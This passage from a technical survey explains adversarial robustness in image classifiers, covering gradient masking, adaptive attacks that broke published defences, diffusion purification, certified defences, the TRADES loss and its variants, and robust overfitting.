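Even the usual check, measuring accuracy under PGD on held-out images, can miss a collapse in robustness. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared. None of the statistics Pan tried on the held-out images revealed the collapse.

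## Why have other defences not displaced it?

PGD training multiplies the compute needed for training and lowers clean accuracy, and even the wide network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Researchers have therefore tried many other defences. Some recode the pixels, some add randomness, some clean the image before classifying it, and some come with a mathematical proof. Several first reported higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, but most of those figures were too high because the first attacks lacked the gradients needed to find existing adversarial examples. The figures fell sharply once researchers designed attacks for each defence.

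### Gradient masking

PGD fails to find adversarial images when the gradient it follows is missing, wrong or very noisy, a problem called gradient masking. The tester may then count a vulnerable image as robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They described three forms and found a way around each.

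Shattered gradients come from operations with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 115 and 116 both round to 128, so the slope is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to move the pixel. Yet lowering the value to 111 makes it round to 96, a large change in the classifier's input. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces the rounding with a smooth function on the backward pass. Often a function that returns its input unchanged is good enough. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps.

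Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time. One such defence resizes and pads each ImageNet image by random amounts. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless against the next, so expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average gradient over several draws. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in each layer, had been tested only against a single-step attack. Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

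Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in sequence, feeding each output into the next run. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along this chain. If each of 100 stages scales the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains, and if each scales it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, an early purifier, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack through the whole chain impractical. An attack using BPDA, which avoids backpropagating through the chain, reduced accuracy to 9%.

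Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger radius doesn't help the attacker;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

### Nine defences from one conference

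The case study in the same paper covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None had a formal proof of its claimed white-box robustness. The table gives accuracy under the new attacks. The L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.031 (about 8/255), except in the last row, where it was half that.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
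| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detection method | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
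| PGD adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of images.

Both defences that survived were forms of adversarial training. It adds no rounding, randomness or long chain of computation to the classifier, so attackers can still use ordinary gradients. The attacks on the network from Mądry and colleagues succeeded on many images, about as many as its designers had reported, and the original evaluation had already checked for the symptoms listed above. Surviving these attacks does not prove robustness, but two years later AutoAttack lowered this network's accuracy under attack by only about three more points. Adversarial training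 can still produce gradient masking, as label leaking under FGSM and the MNIST network's hidden weakness to L2 attacks both showed.

Some of the broken defences had claimed their best results in combination with adversarial training, but such a combination can be less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding shows. The method replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Gradient steps are impossible on such a code, so its designers trained against an attack built specially for it, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own, by replacing the hard steps of the code with smooth ramps on the backward pass. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist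 only weak examples.

### Thirteen more defences

The share of defence papers that reported testing against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence in question, rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the defences had improved too, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. All but one group of designers replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked.

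The new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only known tools. Designers had commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another common mistake was maximising a loss that can be high without a misclassification, so that even a perfect search could fail. Some defences had many parts of which only one or two mattered, and attacking those parts was easier and more effective. Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, attackers often succeeded by picking an ordinary image of another class and searching for a small change to the input that made the network's internal activity match its activity on that image.

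K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input activates different units and the prediction changes abruptly. When a defence like this made the loss hard to differentiate, black-box attacks sometimes worked better than gradient-based ones.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that, as with thermometer encoding, many combinations of a defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. Many papers had claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues concluded more broadly that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

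### Diffusion purification

The main rival today is DiffPure, a descendant of PixelDefend that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a diffusion model as a filter in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to predict the clean version of training images with varying amounts of random noise. DiffPure adds a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to the incoming image, enough to drown out the attacker's small change. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

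This defence is appealing because the classifier needs no retraining and the filter isn't fitted to any particular attack. But with too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the model may reconstruct a convincing image of a different class. In *ADBM*'s (2024) tests, adding more noise steadily raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy.

DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64%, far above the adversarially trained networks of a few years earlier. But DiffPure combines two of the problems from 2018, randomness and a very long chain of computation. Computing an exact gradient through that chain takes a lot of memory, so the original test ran AutoAttack with approximate gradients. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended plain PGD with exact gradients and EOT, and DiffPure's accuracy under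 that attack was 46.84%. *ADBM* used a similar attack and got 45.83%.

BPDA's usual shortcut of treating a defence as if it did nothing gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that these purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, whereas JPEG compression and blurring return something close to their input.

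Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In one widely used library, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other implementations left out some of the ways the input affects a guided purifier's output. Many averaged over too few random draws because they ran the draws one after another. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel, which let them use up to 128.

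*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that even a correctly computed average gradient can mislead an attack, because EOT assumes that most random purifications share a weakness. If some purifications fail when the image is changed in one direction and others fail when it is changed in another, their gradients partly cancel and the average exploits neither weakness. DiffHammer estimates which purifications can be fooled by the same change and gives their gradients more weight. The table shows results for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The second column is accuracy averaged over ten random purifications of each image, and the third counts an image as correct only if all ten are classified correctly.

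| Attack | Average of ten | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack-based, with a loss for diffusion models | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The defence is the same in every row, so the 28-point spread in the second column comes from the attacks. The third column matters when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with a face login. It somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because even without an attack, at least one purified copy in ten is misclassified for nearly a quarter of images. Wang and colleagues tested two other diffusion defences, and the weaker one fell to 16.15% on average.

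### How much of the robustness is randomness?

DiffPure still seems to have some real robustness after these corrections, but researchers disagree about how to measure it. One approach is to fix the purifier's random numbers, show them to the attacker, and then run the purifier with those same numbers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) brought DiffPure down to 16.8% this way, and concluded that the defence mostly evades attacks through randomness and does little to remove the perturbation.

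Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that their purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD with its randomness left free, 59.3% when the attack used EOT, which averages over random draws, and 23.7% with the randomness fixed. The best attacks for two different sets of random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17. On this evidence, EOT is closer to attacking a substitute model than to attacking the real one.

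They also found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original, contrary to the popular idea that it brings the image back. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were an L2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean versions before purification and 3.6 after it. They attribute the classifier's protection to compression. With the random numbers fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different versions of one image from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. The attacker's change shrinks with the cloud, even though the whole cloud moves. Methods that compressed more were more robust, along a fairly regular curve.

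The 23.7% figure assumes that the attacker has the random numbers. Athalye and colleagues' white-box attacker knew the distribution of the random numbers but not their values. A real attacker with one attempt is in the same position, so 23.7% is too pessimistic as a forecast for a deployed system, though it is a better guide to what the purifier does without luck. The attacker's odds also improve with every retry. Kassis and colleagues tested each attacked image on several purifications, using corrected gradients, and got robust accuracy below 17.19%.

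They proposed purifying each image many times and taking a majority vote, which removes much of the benefit an attacker gets from retrying. This partly helped against norm-bounded attacks. They then brought accuracy close to zero, even with voting, by using smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together. Those changes are limited by perceptual similarity rather than an L-p radius, so the result isn't directly comparable with an L-p score. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers drop to 0.0% accuracy under this attack, and proposes a new purifier that keeps substantially more accuracy.

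The most useful comparison with adversarial training comes from Wang and colleagues, who put three purifiers in front of two adversarially trained classifiers. Without a purifier, the classifiers had robust accuracies of 60.0% and 53.1%, both higher than the 42.54% of DiffPure with an ordinary classifier. Under the strongest of four attacks on each, five of the six combinations of purifier and classifier were less robust than the classifier alone, and the sixth matched it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had similarly found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

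### Certified defences

Certified defences prove that no change within some radius can alter the prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a proof covering the chosen radius, so no future attack can lower it.

One kind of proof uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than K × d. The two-input linear classifier used earlier to explain FGSM had a score of 1.3 and an L2 constant of √10, about 3.16, so no change shorter than 1.3 / 3.16 = 0.41 can bring its score to zero. This radius is exact for a linear model. For a deep network, one can multiply the constants of the layers, but the product is often far larger than the network's true constant. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no change is doubled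 by all ten. Lipschitz networks keep every layer's constant close to 1 so that the product stays small, but this restricts what they can learn.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, with p above one half, the smoothed prediction can't change within an L2 radius of

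σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

But p has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, this shows at 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.95, well above the usual L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. But covering the whole L-infinity ball of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of about 1.74, which needs much stronger noise, and that makes images harder to classify. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the certified radii of smoothing as typically smaller than changes people can't see, and Kassis and colleagues object that it needs thousands of samples per image.

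Certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy shouldn't be compared directly, even at the same norm and radius, because the first is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound. A model whose true robust accuracy is 60% might have a certified accuracy of 45% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 63%, and both would be correct. A model with 45% certified accuracy could therefore be more or less robust than another with 63% AutoAttack accuracy. Smoothing complicates the comparison further because its certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy inputs, not to the underlying network.

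Attacking both certified and adversarially trained models gives a fairer comparison. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, say that certified defences often either need much more computation at test time or do worse under attack than adversarially trained models, particularly those trained with synthetic images. Adversarial training gives higher measured robustness at the standard radii but no guarantee, so certified models are still the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee at a small radius.

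### Does RobustBench favour adversarial training?

Adversarially trained models fill the top of the RobustBench leaderboard partly because of its entry rules, so their ranking is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time, which rules out diffusion purification and randomized smoothing before any testing. Huang and colleagues say that, as a consequence, models competitive on RobustBench rely on adversarial training.

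The rule exists because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences, and testing them properly takes more care and computing time. A leaderboard needs one fixed test for every entry, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed test can be adequate for every kind of defence. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a 100-step attack on a diffusion purifier, starting from 64 correctly classified images, took two days on two A100 data-centre GPUs. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about ten months.

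The objection is that the ranking can't show that adversarial training beats the methods it excludes. If a randomised defence were more robust, the ranking would look the same as it does now. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the ranking as proof, so the case for adversarial training has to rest on other evidence.

Quite a lot of that evidence exists. The 2018 and 2020 case studies did not exclude defences for using randomness or optimisation at test time, and the DiffHammer experiments tested purifiers alongside adversarially trained classifiers. RobustBench's two rules also allow some alternatives, such as deterministic Lipschitz networks.

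A recent example shows what the rule guards against. Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, which takes much less compute than adversarial training, and reported 46.0% under AutoAttack. Their method adds random noise at test time. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a simple EOT attack, the figure fell to 17.3%. A leaderboard without the rule would have kept the 46.0% until someone checked it. Huang and colleagues also attacked a similar classifier with its noise fixed. It was more robust than an ordinary network to very small changes, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

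### Recent claims

Papers on new defences continue to report results that would overturn the ranking. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses more noise than earlier purifiers and adds a correction that keeps the output within a ring-shaped region around the original image. It purifies one ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for a later method. The paper reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and presents this as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained models reach 50.24% from scratch and 55.53% from a pretrained starting point at the same radius.

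*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Its network replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours towards agreement, so a disturbance to a few of them should tend to die out. They train the network first to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then on labels, without using any adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with 20 random draws per gradient. The draws are necessary because the oscillators start in random states.

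The paper tests this result more carefully than most. Accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is less effective than the gradient attacks, as expected. But when the oscillator network is attacked with adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, with no knowledge of the target, its accuracy falls to 70.59%, six points below the white-box figure. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further, and that it isn't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

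Their main comparison is also out of date. They compare their 76.63% with 71.29% for DiffPure, a figure that predates the re-evaluations that lowered diffusion purification to about 46% and then further. The robustness is also fragile, because giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raises clean accuracy to 92.06% but cuts robust accuracy to 0.03%.

Even 70.59% would be a remarkable result without adversarial training, since Huang and colleagues report 64.09% for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 with a million synthetic images. But the paper uses only general-purpose attacks, none of which targets the oscillators. Given what happened to DiffPure and the frozen diffusion features, the number is best read as an upper bound that nobody has yet tested hard. The network can also start from fixed states, and a version that did so would satisfy RobustBench's rule on randomness and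 could be tested in the same way as the other models there.

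## What does the TRADES loss change?

Plain PGD training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) replaced the PGD training loss with TRADES, which has two parts and an adjustable weight between them. TRADES has become the usual loss in adversarial training.

### Splitting the robust error

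A model can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may misclassify the image even without an attack, which counts as natural error. Or it may classify the clean image correctly while its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, passes within epsilon of the image. That is boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so its natural error was 12.7%. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%, so its robust error was at least 54.2%. Its boundary error, the difference between the two, was at least 41.5%. More than three quarters of its failures under PGD were on images it classified correctly before the attack.

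Reducing one error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches every epsilon. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input is within epsilon of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. The example is rather artificial because the true label changes inside the ball, which the standard radii for images are meant to prevent. It does not show that the two goals have to conflict on CIFAR-10.

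### From the errors to a loss

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because both are counts that jump when an image crosses the boundary. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth upper bounds. For natural error, the bound is an ordinary classification loss on the clean image.

The bound on boundary error is easiest to see with two classes and a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the boundary is within epsilon of x, then some x′ in the ball around x has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x) × f(x′) is zero or negative. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a), is one example of a loss that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or below. If the loss term for each image is the largest value of such a loss on f(x) × f(x′) over the ball, every image near the boundary contributes at least 1. The average is therefore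 at least the boundary error, even though the term doesn't use the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter than theirs for every distribution of data, though theirs can still be loose on a particular dataset. They tested it on handwritten 1s and 3s and found gaps of 0.006 to 0.007 between the bound and the true quantity, which they considered very small. But the robust error in those experiments was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was bounding.

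For more than two classes, they extended the loss by what they call a heuristic. The version in common use is

cross-entropy of p(x) with the correct label + β × max over x′ in the ball of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much p(x) and p(x′) differ. It is the sum over classes of p(x) × log(p(x) / p(x′)), and it is zero when the two lists are identical. The theory motivates this loss but does not guarantee anything about a ten-class network trained with it.

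### A two-class example

Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The plain adversarial loss depends only on the perturbed image, so it is −log 0.6 = 0.511.

The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and adversarial images. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the adversarial one, the cross-entropy is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.3649 − 0.1386 = 0.2263. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.2263 = 1.463.

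Network B is less confident on the clean image, at 0.7, but gives the same 0.6 on the perturbed one.

| Network | Clean | Perturbed | Plain adversarial loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

The plain loss is the same for both networks. The TRADES loss is lower for A when β = 1, because A is more confident on the clean image, but much lower for B when β = 6, because B's prediction changes less under attack.

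### A different attack

TRADES also changes the attack used during training. The attack searches the ball for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, rather than the one with the highest loss on the correct label. At the clean image that difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to the clean image before the first step, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of an intensity level on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10 the search then runs for ten ordinary PGD steps.

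Because the penalty needs no labels, it also works on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. On images that the network gets wrong, though, the TRADES attack can improve the prediction, and the penalty then trains the network to undo the improvement. Suppose the correct class has a probability of only 0.2 on the clean image, and the attack can either lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.044 for the first change and 0.092 for the second, so the attack raises the probability to 0.4.

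### What raising β does

At β = 0, only the clean loss remains, so training is standard training. As β grows without limit, the lowest loss comes from giving every image the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested values in between with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacking it with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
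| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β gives the best trade-off when β is small. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only one point of robust accuracy and loses two of clean accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

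Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 model, and later work has used similar values. Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments still use TRADES as the base loss, set β to 5 on CIFAR and 10 on ImageNet.

### The original results

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at a radius of about 8/255. They also reimplemented three older methods that add a penalty to the clean loss.

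| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Penalty on changes under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 95.34% | 0% |
| Penalty on wrong labels under attack | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The method in the second row is a useful control. Like TRADES, it penalises changes in the prediction, but it uses random noise instead of an attack. It gives almost no robustness, so the TRADES loss still depends on PGD.

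With β = 6, TRADES was 9.6 points more robust than plain PGD training and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. With β = 1, it was slightly better on both. The β = 6 model's robust accuracy barely changed when the attack ran for 1,000 steps (56.43%), but PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. In *MixACM* (2021), four other adversarially trained WRN-34-10s were 2.6 to 3.9 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. A similar drop for TRADES would leave most of its lead over plain PGD training.

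The two networks differed in more than their loss, which is a bigger problem. Later work found that plain PGD training matches TRADES when stopped early enough, so the loss can't account for all 9.6 points.

TRADES also won an independent competition, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet and had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only the predicted labels, and on average they needed an L2 change 11.41% larger to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up.

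### MART and misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, noticed that adversarial examples are only well defined for images the model classifies correctly, yet adversarial training perturbs every image in the same way. Their method, MART, treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently. It applies the label loss to the perturbed image, as plain PGD training does, and adds a term that lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. It also adds the KL penalty from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability the model gives the correct class on the clean image, so the penalty's weight is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.2.

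MART's extra weight on misclassified images differs from the odd behaviour described above because MART trains the perturbed prediction towards the correct label, whereas TRADES uses the label only for the clean image. MART's penalty pulls the clean and perturbed predictions together, so it can help to correct the clean one.

Several other methods also treat images unequally. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one that varies the number of attack steps by image to find milder examples that harm accuracy less, and another that reweights the loss according to each image's geometry. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* keeps the TRADES penalty and strengthens it for less robust images.

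### The decoupled KL loss

The KL penalty moves both the clean and the perturbed prediction. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proves that the penalty has the same gradients as the sum of a cross-entropy, which moves the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, and a weighted squared error, which moves the clean prediction towards the perturbed one. For each pair of classes, the squared error compares the difference between their scores on the clean image with the same difference on the perturbed image, and weights the result by the product of the two classes' clean probabilities.

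Network A from the earlier example shows both effects. On the perturbed image, the gradient for the correct class's score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so training raises that score. On the clean image, the correct class leads by log 9 = 2.20, compared with log 1.5 = 0.41 on the perturbed one. The difference of 1.79, times the weight 0.9 × 0.1, gives a gradient of 0.16, so the penalty lowers the clean score. The label loss raises the clean score, but its gradient has a magnitude of only 0.1. At β = 6 the penalty's gradient is 0.97, nearly ten times as large, so the network becomes less confident on a clean image that it classified correctly. This is at least part of how TRADES reduces clean accuracy.

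Cui and colleagues made two changes to produce the improved KL loss, or IKL. They let the squared error move both predictions instead of only the clean one. They also took its weights from the average prediction for the image's true class, because a network's prediction on a single hard image can be badly wrong. On CIFAR-100, IKL raised AutoAttack accuracy from 30.29% to 31.91% and clean accuracy from 62.87% to 65.76%. The first change alone reached only 30.42% AutoAttack accuracy, so most of that gain came from the class averages. Smoothing those averages by raising the temperature from 1 to 4, which spreads probability more evenly over the classes, added nearly 6 points of clean accuracy and about half a point of robust accuracy.

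On CIFAR-10 without synthetic data, Huang and colleagues list IKL at 57.15% under AutoAttack and their baseline at 55.27%. That 1.9-point gap probably overstates the loss's benefit, because Cui and colleagues built IKL on an improved version of TRADES, in which the radius grows during training and the weights also undergo small worst-case changes (adversarial weight perturbation). Weight perturbation with the ordinary KL penalty reaches 56.17%, and Cui and colleagues' own paper gives 57.09% for IKL, so about 0.9 points is a fairer estimate.

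### Does the loss still matter when data is plentiful?

Researchers now train the strongest CIFAR models on millions of synthetic images, and IKL helps less there. These are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255.

| Dataset | Synthetic images | KL penalty | IKL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.17% | 57.09% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.75% | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 30.29% | 31.91% | 1.62 |
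| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 38.83% | 39.18% | 0.35 |

The rows with synthetic data are the cleaner comparisons, since Cui and colleagues copied an existing training recipe and replaced only the loss. The CIFAR-10 gain amounts to 44 test images out of 10,000, but in Huang and colleagues' table, clean accuracy falls from 92.44% to 92.16%, and accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5 falls from 70.25% to 69.61%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 1.3 points.

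Extra data raises robust accuracy far more than IKL does. With the ordinary KL penalty, a WRN-28-10 reaches 63.96% with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second run also trained for three times as many epochs. Huang and colleagues put IKL among the methods that target robust overfitting. If IKL helps by reducing overfitting, its gain should be smaller when there is a large supply of new images, which already reduces overfitting.

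These comparisons are between versions of the KL penalty. None of them tests TRADES against plain PGD training on the same 20 million images, so they don't show how much TRADES itself still contributes.

An addition to the loss can still help if it brings in new information. Huang and colleagues add a term that rewards the classifier when its internal features on an attacked image resemble those of a frozen diffusion model. With 20 million synthetic images, this raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.55 points, only slightly more than IKL did, but it also raised clean accuracy by 0.73 points and accuracy under L2 attacks by 1.5 points. On a vision transformer trained with the same number of images, robust accuracy rose by 1.27 points. The choice of features matters, because in a test with 1 million synthetic images, features from a network of the same design that they had trained to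 classify noisy images gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, below the 63.35% they list without the extra term.

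## Why does robustness fall late in training, and what does early stopping recover?

Much of TRADES's lead over plain PGD training came from when each run stopped. In ordinary deep learning this rarely matters, because test accuracy tends to improve or level off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network's robust test error (100% minus its robust accuracy) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while robust error on the training images kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

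Clean error went slightly the other way, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

The loss rises even more steeply than the error. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18 whose cross-entropy on attacked test images reached about 4. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give 2.3. Most of the excess came from images the network already misclassified, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

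### How widespread the effect is

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits cut from street photographs.

| Dataset | Norm | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
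|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | L2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
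| ImageNet | L2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

The radii are the usual ones, except that the paper gives three different values for L2 on ImageNet. The ImageNet rows are also the least reliable. For these, Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models, and the final L-infinity error had a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean error also rose sharply, so robust overfitting may not have been the only problem.

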